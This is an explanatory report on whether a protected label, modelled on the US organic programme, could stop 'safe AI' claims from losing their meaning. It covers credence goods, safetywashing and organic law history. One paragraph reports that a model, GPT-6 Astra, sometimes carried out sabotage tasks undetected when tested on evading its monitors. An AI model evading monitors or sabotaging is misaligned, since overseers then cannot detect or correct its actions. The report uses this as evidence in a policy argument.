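# The US organic label as a model for protecting "safe AI" claims

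## What is a protected label, and why might "safe AI" need one?

A protected label is a word or mark that sellers may legally use only after meeting a set standard. In the United States, the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 (OFPA) reserves the word "organic" for farm products that meet a federal standard, under a programme in force since 2002. A grower who sells lettuce as organic when it doesn't meet that standard breaks the law, even if the lettuce is of high quality.

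The word "safe" has no such reserved meaning when a company applies it to an AI system, although the general rules against deceptive advertising still cover it. Could a regime like the organic one keep "safe AI" from losing its meaning, and would it still work when inspectors have to examine an AI system instead of a farm?

### Qualities that buyers cannot check

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Clothes are a search good because a shopper can inspect them before paying, while wine is an experience good because the buyer has to drink it to judge it. Dulleck, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, gives these examples and credits Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with adding credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Whether a farmer used synthetic fertiliser is a credence quality, because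 a shopper cannot tell by looking at a carrot or eating it. Lynch, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), wrote in *Congress Mandates National Organic Food Standards* in early 1991 that shoppers cannot recognise organic food by looking at it, so they depend on what sellers tell them.

Darby and Karni had repairs and medicine in mind. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) restates the argument. A mechanic diagnoses the fault and also sells the repair. The customer can tell that the car now runs, but not whether it needed all that work, so mechanics are tempted to prescribe too much, and competition does not remove the temptation. The paper cites field evidence of this. Taxi drivers in Athens took passengers who knew less about the best route on significantly longer detours, and in the Swiss canton of Ticino the general population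 had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. An AI developer that tests and sells its own model is in a related position, because it profits from a favourable test result.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what this does to honest sellers. In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot see quality, so all cars have the same price. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. A buyer values that car at 0.75, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because owners of the better remaining cars then stop offering them. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality on offer is *p*/2,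 which is worth only 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

The total collapse depends on those particular numbers, and sales would continue if buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do. The incentive behind the collapse is much more general. When buyers judge a whole group by its average, a seller who pays for better quality gets little of the reward, because most of it goes to the rest of the group. If anyone may write "organic" on a crate, a farmer who weeds by hand bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with farmers who spray herbicide.

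Akerlof's car owners learn the quality of their car after driving it for a while. Buyers never find out whether a product has a credence quality, so repeat custom and reputation do much less to discipline sellers. A signal that buyers have reason to believe can help, but Akerlof added that the certifier must be credible. Credible signals were scarce in the organic trade before the 1990 law. According to Lynch, processed foods labelled "organic" contained anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent organic ingredients. In a 1989 survey of California shoppers, more than half checked the claim by reading labels or display signs, over 40 per cent relied on the seller's reputation, and only about 20 per cent looked for a private certification seal.

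AI safety largely fits this description. Users notice some failures at once, such as a chatbot's rude answer. But *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) classes fairness and safety against rare threats as credence attributes, because they show up only as trends over many observations. The paper calls facts that are even harder to check "Potemkin" attributes. For example, nobody outside a company can tell how thoroughly it tested a system before release.

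*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI. It argues that a firm that pays for safety teams and hostile testing cannot charge more for them, because its careless competitors use the same marketing language. Openness can even cost a firm money that silence would not, because publishing a system's weaknesses gives plaintiffs and rivals a list of them. The paper also cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73 per cent thought that stronger responsible-AI practices made financial success more likely, while 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. The sample is small, and the paper, published by a body called the Digital Trust Council, makes a case for certification. Still, if professional investors cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, ordinary customers are unlikely to do better.

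### "Safe" as a selling point

AI developers use the word "safe" to compete. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in the summer of 2026 (*System Card*, dated July 24). The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, called it "our safest model yet" and, in the same sentence, limited the claim to avoiding reckless actions with effects that are hard to reverse. It also called Opus 5 Anthropic's "most aligned model to date", based on an automated audit that Anthropic designed and ran itself. Customers can read the audit's result but have no independent check on it.

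OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discloses that Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The overview adds that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. In tests that told the model to evade its monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. Astra therefore handles dangerous requests better than Sol did, but it could do more damage if its safeguards failed. Anyone who wanted to reduce these disclosures to one word on a label would have to decide which of those two facts "safe" refers to.

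Toy makers make blunter safety claims. Miko, which makes a talking robot for children, promises "No unsafe conversations" and "kid-safe AI your family can trust" in *Safety, Privacy & Responsible AI*. In *AI Child Safety*, bondu, which makes a talking stuffed dinosaur, offers a "safe, age-appropriate, and positive experience". Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, tested both companies' toys and Grem, a plush alien. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (January 14, 2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable".

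That rating covers AI toys as a class and considers privacy and emotional attachment as well as what the toys talk about, so it does not show that any particular sentence in the advertising was false. Grem's maker, Curio, answered that it designs its products around parental permission and control and had worked with an outside organisation on children's online safety, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). The testers and the makers had different ideas of what makes a toy safe, and parents had no common standard to hold either of them to. Private organisations have started to offer safety marks of their own. The kidSAFE Seal Program, which runs a children's safety seal, lists an AI robot as a member since 2026 in *MiAi Chatbot*. One AI laboratory, Safe Superintelligence Inc., even puts the claim in its name, and its *Superintelligence is within reach*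 announces "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

### Safetywashing

A safety claim can also mislead even when every number in it is correct. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. To find out how easily this could happen, they scored a set of chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and extracted the single factor that best explained the differences between models. This capability factor accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark (a standard test with a score) matched their ranking on the capability factor.

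Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. For MT-Bench, then commonly used to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7 per cent. Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 per cent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams meant to measure the same thing. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the resulting rise in its "safety" score. On other tests, more capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and knew far more that would help someone build a weapon.

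Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability improves some properties of a model, such as truthfulness. One can argue that customers have no reason to care whether a model gives fewer false answers because it is bigger or for some other reason. Ren and colleagues object that the word "safety" suggests lower risk overall, when the same growth in capability has raised the risk of misuse. They name public relations as one source of safetywashing, and advise developers to claim better safety only where safety has improved by more than greater capability alone would explain.

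The models in that study are old now, but the measurement problem remains. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, and BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues say the weak agreement may mean that some of the tests are bad, or that a word like "bias" covers several different things. Either way, a regulator who wanted to write "scores well on safety tests" into a standard would first have to choose the tests, and the choice would change which models passed.

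### Process claims and property claims

A process claim, such as "grown without synthetic fertiliser", describes how a product was made, while a property claim, such as "free of pesticide", describes the finished product. A process claim can be true when the related property claim is false. For example, a farmer who never sprays may still harvest a crop with traces of pesticide on it. For AI, a process claim would be "outside experts tried to break this model before release", and a property claim would be "this model will not help make a weapon". bondu makes both kinds of claim about its toy on the same page. Its process claim is that it ran trials for more than 18 months with over 2,200 families, and its property claim is that the toy will never guide a child to play with fire.

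Organic is a process label, which means it describes how food is produced. Lynch noted that when Congress passed the 1990 law, it made no scientific judgement that organic food is healthier, more nutritious or better tasting. Many shoppers still thought the label made a claim about the food itself. In the California survey, 86 per cent knew that organic growers don't use pesticides, but nearly 46 per cent also wrongly took "organic" to mean "residue free".

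Most customers would misread AI certificates in the same way, taking a certificate that a developer followed a careful procedure to mean that the product is harmless. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think this is a good reason to certify real-world outcomes instead of internal procedure. The practical objection is that an inspector can check a procedure against records, whereas a promise like "will not help make a weapon" covers every conversation anyone might have with the model.

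### Who does what in a label regime

Any protected label needs someone to set the standard, certify the sellers who meet it, accredit the certifiers, and punish misuse of the label.

USDA sets the standard for organic food through an office called the National Organic Program, which is advised by the National Organic Standards Board, a panel of 15 appointed outsiders. Private and state bodies called certifiers inspect farms and food businesses and grant or refuse certification. The National Organic Program accredits the certifiers, meaning it officially approves them, and takes action against sellers who misuse the word "organic." The program therefore delegates only inspection and certification, and inspecting farms takes more people and travel than any other part of the system.

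Cihon and colleagues further divide certification between an assessor, who examines the product, and a certifier, who awards the mark. Organic certifiers do both. When a seller awards itself the mark, Cihon and colleagues call it self-certification and point out the conflict of interest. No outside certifier backed Anthropic's "safest model yet" claim, and Anthropic itself chose what "safest" would mean.

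### Four routes to dilution

Dilution is the loss of a label's meaning, and it can come about in four ways.

- **A looser standard.** The rule itself asks for less than it did, for instance if USDA were to shorten the three years that a field must go without forbidden substances before its crops count as organic.
- **Wider exceptions.** The rule stays as it was, and the list of things it does not apply to grows.
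- **Weaker checks.** Standard and exceptions both stay put, but inspectors come less often or see less when they come, and more cheats get through.
- **Use of the word outside its rules.** Sellers put it on goods that nobody has certified, or on goods that the standard never covered.

When checks weaken or people use a label loosely, the label stops matching the facts. Cihon and colleagues call this "symbol-substance decoupling", and their AI example is a company that proclaims ethical principles but does not enforce them. They distinguish it from "means-ends decoupling", in which everyone obeys the criteria but the criteria do not achieve their purpose. A label can have this second problem from its first day, without any dilution. For example, an AI safety standard would have it if its test measured reasoning instead of safety.

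Looser standards and wider exceptions are harder to judge, since not every change to a rule makes the label less meaningful. Organic growers may control pests with synthetic pheromones, which are copies of insect scents. The natural version is very hard to collect, and Lynch described the synthetic one as effective and ecologically benign. People who take "organic" to mean that no synthetic substance went into the crop will think this exception dilutes the label, while those who take it to mean farming that does little harm to soil and wildlife will think the rule is working as it should.

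## How does the organic regime work, from statute to seal?

Before 1990, the meaning of "organic" depended on the state where a farmer sold the crop and on the group, if any, that had certified the farm. Lynch dates the first serious effort to control the word's use to 1973, when California Certified Organic Farmers wrote a common standard for growers and set up a programme to check farms against it. Soon afterwards, Oregon enacted the country's first legal definition of "organically grown". By early 1991, 22 states had organic laws or regulations, and more than 30 public and private groups certified farms and foods.

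These standards were very similar, but their small differences still forced farmers and processors to produce and label goods differently for interstate trade. There was no national definition, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to investigate suspected mislabelling case by case. Annual organic sales grew from $174 million in 1980 to $1.25 billion in 1989. Claims became more expensive to verify because food was travelling further from farm to shop, and the rising price premium made false claims more profitable.

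The organic industry asked Congress to regulate it. A consumer group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, joined the request, and so did the American Farm Bureau Federation and the states' agriculture departments, according to *Organic Foods and the USDA National Organic Program*, a Congressional Research Service report (Rawson 2003). Organic businesses feared that competing standards would weaken buyers' trust. Differing standards also made foods with many ingredients hard to label. Meat producers could not use the word "organic" at all, because federal inspectors did not allow it on meat without a federal standard, and exporters found foreign markets harder to enter.

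Farm chemicals were also in the news. *State and Federal Organic Food Certification Laws* (Bones, 1992) recounts the 1989 alarm over Alar, a ripening agent for apples. An environmental group identified it as a carcinogen, while federal officials assured a Senate subcommittee that the apples posed no imminent risk. Some conventional food producers worried that a federal organic label would make shoppers think ordinary food was unsafe. Others doubted that the industry could afford the cost, which Lynch put at about $31 million a year in federal money and $19 million in fees, or 4 per cent of organic sales in total.

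Congress passed OFPA in November 1990 and expected the programme to be running by October 1993, but it took nine years longer. The standards board had no money in its first year, and the public rejected USDA's first draft rule in 1997. USDA published the final rule in December 2000, and sellers had to comply from October 21, 2002. Rawson also attributes the delay to pressure on USDA not to write an organic standard that implied other farming methods were unsafe, since most of the farmers it served used synthetic fertiliser and pesticide.

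### The reserved word

The central prohibition is in section 2106 of OFPA, which appears as section 6505 in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. A person may sell or label a farm product as organic only if it meets the Act's requirements. The section also bans any label or "other market information" that implies "directly or indirectly" that a product was made using organic methods when it does not meet those requirements. A grower whose lettuce did not meet them would break this rule by selling it under a banner praising the farm's organic methods, even if the crates themselves were unmarked.

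The law protects the word "organic" but leaves similar claims open to everyone, so shoppers must work out for themselves what those claims mean. Lynch noted that a farmer who avoids pesticides but does not follow the other organic rules could still write "produced without pesticides". According to Rawson, USDA's revised proposal of 2000 also allowed phrases such as "sustainably harvested", as long as they did not suggest that the product met the organic standard.

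Sellers with stricter standards lose some freedom too. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Organic Food Standards May Violate First Amendment* (2000) objected that USDA was imposing one definition on a concept that means different things to different people, and prohibiting stricter standards as well as looser ones. This is partly right. A private organisation may add its own mark to a certified product, but according to Rawson, it may describe the mark's requirements only as additional to the federal ones, not as superior. A state may set stricter rules if USDA approves them and they do not discriminate against organic goods from other states. Congress accepted this loss because it wanted one consistent meaning, which is one of the purposes listed in section 2102 of OFPA.

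OFPA exempts anyone who sells no more than $5,000 of farm products a year. USDA's regulations still require these small sellers to follow the growing rules, but not to be certified. They may call their own produce organic, but they may not use the USDA seal, and other companies may not count these sellers' crops as organic ingredients.

### What a farmer has to do

Section 2105 sets three conditions for an organic crop. The farmer must grow it without synthetic chemicals, except those the law allows. The land must have gone without prohibited substances for the three years before harvest, so a field sprayed with one in June 2023 could not yield an organic crop until June 2026. The farmer must follow an organic plan agreed with the certifier.

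The first condition depends on the word "synthetic", which U.S. Code's *Organic Certification* (2015) defines in section 2103. A substance is synthetic if it is made by a chemical process or by chemically changing something extracted from a plant, animal or mineral. Substances that living things create naturally do not count. For example, phosphate rock is still natural after grinding, but becomes synthetic when treated with acid to make superphosphate fertiliser.

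Farmers may use any natural substance the rules don't prohibit, but only the synthetic substances the rules allow. OFPA itself bans long-lasting natural poisons such as arsenic and lead salts, and USDA's final rule also prohibits genetic engineering, irradiation and sewage sludge.

The organic plan turns these rules into commitments for a particular farm. It must explain how the farmer will keep the soil fertile through tillage, crop rotation and manure. If the farmer spreads raw manure on a food crop other than a perennial, the plan must leave at least 60 days between spreading and harvest. The farmer also records every substance applied to the fields, with the date, rate, method and name of the person who applied it, and keeps these records for five years. An inspector can later compare the plan with the records, the receipts and the state of the fields.

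Everything in this list concerns conduct. While USDA was writing the rule, some commenters asked for a definition of forbidden genetic engineering that covered the resulting products as well as the methods. The Agricultural Marketing Service, the USDA agency that houses the programme, refused in *National Organic Program* (2000) because "the emphasis and basis of these standards is on process, not product".

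### Inspection, testing and the certifiers

Section 2107 requires the certifier to inspect each certified farm and food business on site every year. The business must also declare every year that everything it sold as organic followed the rules. Certifiers must periodically test products for residues, and the public has a right to see certification documents and laboratory results.

Residue tests help enforce the process rules, but the law does not treat a clean result as proof that a crop is organic. An apple that tests clean is not organic if its grower sprayed it with a prohibited pesticide that has since broken down. Under section 2112, as printed in the U.S. Code, officials or the certifier must investigate any detectable pesticide residue, and they may require the farmer to prove that nobody applied the substance. The product loses the label if someone applied a prohibited substance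 on purpose, or if the residue is higher than unavoidable contamination would explain. USDA set that limit at 5 per cent of the residue that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tolerates, according to the State Department's *USDA Releases National Organic Food Standards* (2000). If EPA tolerates 1 part per million of a pesticide on apples, the organic limit is 0.05 parts per million, so an apple with a trace of spray from a neighbour's orchard can stay organic.

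Under section 2115, a certifier's accreditation lasts for up to five years at a time. Certifiers need expertise in organic methods and enough inspectors to do the work. To prevent conflicts of interest, section 2116 of the Act (section 6515 in the U.S. Code) bars a certifier from inspecting a business in which it or one of its employees has, or has ever had, a commercial interest, including consultancy. The certifier may accept nothing from the business except the prescribed fees, and may not sell separate advice on organic methods. These rules keep certifiers from judging the results of their own advice, but certifiers still depend on fees from the farms they inspect.

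The penalties for certifiers are severe on paper. A private certifier that falsely or negligently approves a business loses its accreditation and cannot regain it for at least three years. USDA must then promptly decide whether the farms that certifier approved can keep their certification, since an honest farmer may have hired a bad certifier. OFPA also requires the Secretary of Agriculture to consider a peer review panel's report before accrediting a certifier, but its next paragraph only permits the Secretary to set up such a panel.

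In the 2018 farm bill, Congress extended these controls along the supply chain. Organic imports now need an electronic certificate that USDA can track, and USDA can suspend a single office of a certifier, including one abroad. Congress also told USDA to require more kinds of business that handle organic goods to be certified. USDA did so in the Agricultural Marketing Service's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), which attributes fraud to gaps in oversight and high organic prices.

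### The National List and the board's veto

No farm can do entirely without synthetic materials, so the law needs a way to allow exceptions without undermining the rule. Section 2118 creates the National List, which names each permitted synthetic substance "by specific use or application", so a chemical allowed for cleaning equipment is not automatically allowed on crops.

A synthetic substance must pass three tests in section 6517 of the U.S. Code. Its use must not harm human health or the environment, must be necessary because no wholly natural substitute is available, and must be consistent with organic farming. Any synthetic active ingredient must also belong to a category that Congress listed in the Act, such as soaps, pheromones, copper and sulphur compounds, or livestock medicines.

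Suppose a company wants organic growers to use its new synthetic soap against aphids. It petitions the National Organic Standards Board, as anyone may. The board considers how toxic the soap is, how long it persists, what it does to soil organisms and what alternatives growers have, and it can consult a technical panel of scientists. If two-thirds of the votes favour the soap, the board recommends it to the Secretary of Agriculture, who consults EPA and the Department of Health and Human Services and publishes the proposal for public comment. The Secretary can reject the board's recommendation but cannot allow the soap without one.

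The board's one real power is its veto over exemptions for synthetic substances. Under section 2118, the Secretary "may not include exemptions" for synthetic substances the board has not proposed. On everything else the board only advises, so USDA could ignore a recommendation that organic cows spend more days on pasture. The Organic Trade Association's *Implementing The Organic Foods Production Act* (2003) told the industry's members that the Secretary "has final authority" over the regulations. The veto therefore guards against only one of the four routes to dilution, wider exceptions, and only where the exception is a synthetic substance. It does not prevent a weaker rule on animal welfare or a cut in inspections.

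Exemptions and prohibitions on the National List also expire unless the board has reviewed them within the past five years and the Secretary has renewed them. This sunset clause makes the rules stricter when an exemption for a synthetic substance lapses, but looser when a prohibition on a natural poison lapses, because farmers could then use the poison. The clause requires the board to review each entry but does not specify the vote needed to keep one, which USDA and its critics later fought over.

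### Who sits on the board

Section 2119 divides the board's 15 seats among people with different interests. Four go to organic farmers, two to handlers (companies that process, pack or store organic food) and one to a retailer. Three go to experts in environmental protection, three to representatives of public or consumer interest groups, one to a scientist and one to a certifier. Members serve five-year terms without pay and normally cannot serve two in a row.

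The law requires two-thirds of the votes cast, so a motion needs 10 votes when all 15 members vote. The seven farmers, handlers and retailers then need three allies to add a substance to the list, and any six members can stop them. The three environmental experts and three consumer representatives could therefore block every new synthetic substance if they voted together. Eight members make a quorum, and if only eight voted, six votes would be enough to pass a motion.

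The board's independence is limited because the Secretary of Agriculture appoints all its members. The Secretary must choose from nominations and fill each category, but can still favour the nominees most likely to agree with USDA.

The 2018 farm bill made two changes to the board that remain in the current U.S. Code. Employees of farms, handlers and retailers can now fill seats that the Act had reserved for owners or operators. Congress also specified that the two-thirds vote the Act already required for motions in general applies to any motion to amend the National List. Because removing a substance also amends the list, the rule makes it harder to remove substances as well as to add them.

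The Cornucopia Institute, an advocacy group that often criticises USDA's handling of the programme, called the board provisions "an affront to the organic farming community" in *Congress Agrees with Cornucopia* (2018). The change to the seats has some merit, because a farm manager may know as much about growing crops as the farm's owner and may find it easier to spare the time for unpaid work. But four of the seats exist to give farmers a voice, and an employee of a large company, unlike an independent farmer, depends on that company for a living.

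### From ingredients to the label

A carrot either meets the organic standard or does not, but a jar of sauce may contain organic tomatoes and ordinary spices. USDA deals with mixtures through tiers, which the eCFR's *Labels, Labeling, and Market Information* sets out. (The eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations.)

| Claim | Minimum organic content | USDA seal |
|---|---|---|
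| "100 percent organic" | 100 per cent | Allowed |
| "Organic" | 95 per cent | Allowed |
| "Made with organic" (named ingredients) | 70 per cent | Not allowed |
| "Organic" only in the ingredient list | No minimum | Not allowed |

The percentages leave out added water and salt. If water counted as organic, a company could reach 95 per cent by watering down its product. If a jar holds 1,000 g of sauce, including 50 g of added water and salt, the percentages are based on the other 950 g. To call the sauce "organic", the maker needs at least 902.5 g of organic ingredients, which leaves at most 47.5 g for non-organic ones. With 48 g of non-organic ingredients, the organic share falls to 94.95 per cent. The regulation requires the maker to round this down to 94, so the sauce can't be labelled "organic". To be labelled "made with organic tomatoes", the same jar needs only 665 g of organic ingredients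 and can hold up to 285 g of others.

Any non-organic farm ingredient in the last 47.5 g of the "organic" sauce must be on the National List, and the maker may use it only when no organic version is commercially available. The Organic Trade Association's *National List of Allowed and Prohibited Substances* gives Turkish bay leaves as an example. Non-farm ingredients, such as yeast, must also be on the list. The rules are looser for the 285 g in the "made with" jar, which may come from conventional farms, but not from genetically engineered crops, irradiated food or land treated with sewage sludge.

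USDA set a stricter standard for the "made with" tier than Congress required. OFPA let the department allow the claim for products with at least 50 per cent organic ingredients, and the final rule raised the minimum to 70. Under the rule, the "made with" statement can name at most three ingredients or food groups, in letters no more than half the size of the largest type on the panel.

Packages in the top three tiers must name the certifier that approved the company responsible for the finished product, so a suspicious buyer knows whom to ask. The seal is voluntary, but the Agricultural Marketing Service assumed that companies would choose to display it because it helps them sell. The arrangement depends on ingredients having weights that a certifier can check against a recipe. An AI system has no comparable unit of safety, so nobody could certify a model as "95 per cent safe" by adding up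 its parts.

### Penalties for misusing the word

Section 2120 covers sellers who break the rules. Anyone who knowingly sells or labels a product as organic in violation of the Act faces a civil penalty. The U.S. Code sets the maximum at $10,000, which USDA adjusts for inflation. Lying to USDA, a state official or a certifier is a crime under the general federal law against false statements. USDA can also bar an offender from certification for five years, but can shorten or waive the ban if it thinks that would serve the programme. For a large organic business, five years without the label would probably cost far more than the fine.

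To build a case, USDA can subpoena witnesses and demand the records that certified businesses must keep. Certifiers must report violations immediately and, since 2018, share confidential business information with federal investigators during an active investigation. USDA must still prove that the seller acted "knowingly", so a shop that innocently resells mislabelled grain does not owe the penalty, even though its customers did not get what they paid for.

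### What the label does not promise

Like Congress, USDA avoided presenting organic food as healthier. When Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman released the final standards in December 2000, he called the organic label "a marketing tool" and "not a statement about food safety" (quoted in *Alternative Organic*, 2018).

A file from the White House Domestic Policy Council, written after the 1997 draft, records USDA's position that the standard was "solely a marketing description". It also raises "a serious question" about whether shoppers would take the label as a sign of a safer product, especially from an administration that had long promoted food safety. The statute makes marketing and safety harder to separate, because it bars a synthetic substance from the National List if its use would harm human health, even though the label makes no health promise about the finished food.

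### Where the regime stops

OFPA covers farm products sold "for human or livestock consumption", a phrase that fits food and animal feed better than shampoo or T-shirts. In the programme's first years, USDA let makers of cosmetics and textiles seek certification if their products contained farm ingredients, but it then excluded cosmetics. California Healthline's *Personal-Care Products, Cosmetics Can No Longer Be Certified Organic by USDA* quotes Barbara Robinson, who ran the programme, as saying that nothing in the law contemplated extending the programme to cosmetics. USDA later reversed the exclusion, so a lotion that meets the food standard can again earn certification.

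The organic standard was written for food and contains little about making soap. FDA's *"Organic" Cosmetics* (2010) states that the agency, which regulates cosmetics, has no definition of "organic" and refers companies to USDA's rules for organic claims. *Understanding Standards for Personal Care Products*, from the organic certifier Oregon Tilth, says that neither agency has rules that clearly define "organic" cosmetics. Oregon Tilth uses a private standard, NSF/ANSI 305, for such products. Shoppers who know the word from food have no reason to suspect that different rules apply to shampoo.

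Truly Organic, a Miami Beach company that sold bath and beauty products, shows how a seller could exploit this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general law against deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had advertised its products as "100% organic" and "USDA organic" since at least 2015. According to the FTC, none of the products were certified organic, many contained non-organic ingredients, and some soaps and bath bombs contained no organic ingredients at all.

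USDA had already told Truly Organic in May 2016 about complaints that it was breaking the organic rules. The chief executive, Maxx Harley Appelman, replied the same day that the company had removed the USDA seal from everything. The next day, the FTC says, Appelman wrote to a national retailer that "everything is certified organic". USDA issued a formal warning in June and closed its investigation on the understanding that the false claims had stopped. But the company was still sending labels with false certification claims to online influencers. It also replaced the name on another firm's certificate with its own and gave the document to third parties as proof of certification.

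In September 2019 the company and Appelman agreed to pay $1.76 million to settle the case. LexBlog's *The FTC Gets Real About Fake Organic Claims* (2019) reports that the FTC had never before obtained money over deceptive "organic" claims. The court order forbids the defendants to make false or unsupported claims that a product is organic, or to falsely claim that an outside body has evaluated its environmental or health benefits. The FTC, which has no organic standard of its own, settled the case more than three years after USDA's first letter. It could win because the company had claimed a certification that it plainly did not have. The FTC would have had a harder case against a seller who put only the word "organic" on a shampoo, since it would first have had to establish what buyers take the word to mean there.

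The FTC also advised other businesses that a brand name like "Truly Organic" can itself convey a claim. By that reasoning, a company called Safe Superintelligence Inc. might have to be ready to support the claim in its name.

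## Has the organic standard been diluted, and how?

USDA, Congress and the courts have repeatedly changed the organic standard since 1997, sometimes loosening it and sometimes tightening it. These changes are separate from violations of the rules, such as Truly Organic's. People often disagree about whether a change loosened or tightened the standard because they disagree about what the label is for. In *Regulating Organic*, law professor Morath borrows a distinction from Michael Haedicke's book *Organizing Organic* between people who want organic farming to transform agriculture and people who want the organic market to grow. Someone who wants transformation may see a new exemption as a betrayal, while someone who wants growth may welcome it because it brings more land under organic rules. Morath thinks the desire for market growth now dominates federal policy.

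### The 1997 draft

USDA normally has to publish a draft of a new rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect. Its first draft of the organic rule, published in December 1997, would have allowed genetic engineering, irradiation and sewage sludge in organic production. *The Manic Organic Panic* (Jones, 2006) reports that the draft drew 275,603 comments, more than any other USDA regulation had, and that almost all of them opposed these practices. USDA left out all three practices when it reissued the rule in 2000, according to Food Quality & Safety.

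There was a case for allowing at least one of the three, irradiation, which kills bacteria and leaves no chemical residue. It would be hard to object to if the organic label described the food itself. But the label describes how food is produced, and growers and shoppers had used the word "organic" for decades before USDA took charge of it. They had a fairly clear idea of which processes it excluded. The draft never took effect, so it did not dilute the label.

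### The 2003 feed clause

Congress loosened the standard four months after it came into force. OFPA requires organic livestock to eat organic feed. In February 2003, Congress used an unrelated clause, or rider, in a large spending bill to bar USDA from spending money to enforce that requirement unless the department found that organic feed was available at no more than twice the price of ordinary feed.

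Fieldale Farms, a poultry company in Georgia, had complained that it could not get enough organic feed at a reasonable price. The rider did not change the text of the standard, but it would have let a company raise chickens on conventional grain and still sell them as organic. Farmers who were already paying for organic feed would have had to compete with those chickens. They and much of the organic industry protested, and Congress repealed the rider in April 2003 in a bill that mainly paid for the war in Iraq.

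### Harvey's lawsuit

Arthur Harvey grew organic blueberries in Maine, inspected farms for certifiers and bought organic food. In October 2002, when sellers first had to comply with the standard, he sued USDA without a lawyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Harvey v. Veneman and the National Organic Program* (2006). He argued that nine provisions of the final rule were looser than OFPA allowed. The trial court ruled for USDA on all nine. Harvey appealed on seven, and in January 2005 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit sided with him on three (*Harvey v. Veneman*, 2005).

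The court first had to decide whether Harvey had suffered an injury that entitled him to sue. He said that looser rules degraded the food he bought as organic, and the judges accepted this. In effect, they treated dilution as a harm to shoppers, even though shoppers cannot detect it in the food.

Harvey's first success concerned non-organic farm ingredients in processed food. The rule named five, including cornstarch and pectin, but also had a sentence allowing "any" non-organic farm product that was not commercially available in organic form. Harvey feared that each certifier could approve any ingredient a company said it could not find organic. USDA's lawyers replied that the rule allowed only the five named ingredients, although the department had read the rule more broadly when publishing it in 2000. The appeals court ordered a declaration that there was no blanket exemption.

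He also won on dairy cows. When a farmer converted a whole herd to organic production, the rule required the cows' feed to be at least 80 per cent organic for nine months and fully organic for the next three, after which their milk could carry the label. If a cow ate the same amount every month, up to 15 per cent of her feed over the year could be non-organic. OFPA requires organic management for the full 12 months, and the judges found no exception in it for herds.

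The third ruling alarmed the industry. USDA's rule allowed 38 synthetic substances in processed food labelled "organic", but OFPA forbade processors to "add any synthetic ingredient during the processing" of an organic product. The Act's section on the National List allowed certain synthetic substances in "production", which the Act defines as growing food, but only non-synthetic substances in processing. USDA argued that the Act was ambiguous, because other parts of the section mention "farming or handling" together, and that the department could therefore settle its meaning. The judges found no ambiguity and ruled USDA's provisions invalid.

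Harvey lost his other four claims. For instance, the court let certifiers put their own seals on "made with organic" products, and it let USDA exempt wholesalers who handle only sealed packages from certification.

### Congress answers with six words

The trial court gave USDA a year to write new rules and a second year to start enforcing them, so companies had until June 2007. Congress amended OFPA well before then. The Organic Trade Association proposed the amendment, and negotiators reconciling the House and Senate versions of the farm spending bill added it in late October 2005. It became law on November 10.

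Congress inserted the words "not appearing on the National List" after "any synthetic ingredient". It also deleted the clause that had kept synthetic substances used in processing off the list. It allowed dairy farmers to feed their cows crops from their own land in its third year of organic management, before those crops could be sold as organic. And it authorized USDA to develop an emergency procedure for listing, for up to 12 months at a time, ingredients that were unavailable in organic form.

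The industry's main argument was that the ruling would affect a large share of organic food. The International Dairy Foods Association (IDFA), which lobbied for the amendment alongside the Organic Trade Association, cited an estimate that more than 90 per cent of multi-ingredient organic foods would otherwise have lost their organic status. It did not say who made the estimate or how. A large figure is plausible, because many of the listed synthetic substances have everyday uses. Ammonium bicarbonate, for example, makes biscuits rise. But most of these foods could still have used the word "organic" in a weaker claim. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court amended its decision to clarify that the ban did not cover "made with organic" products. A biscuit maker could have moved down a tier and sold biscuits "made with organic wheat", losing the USDA seal and probably some of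 the price premium.

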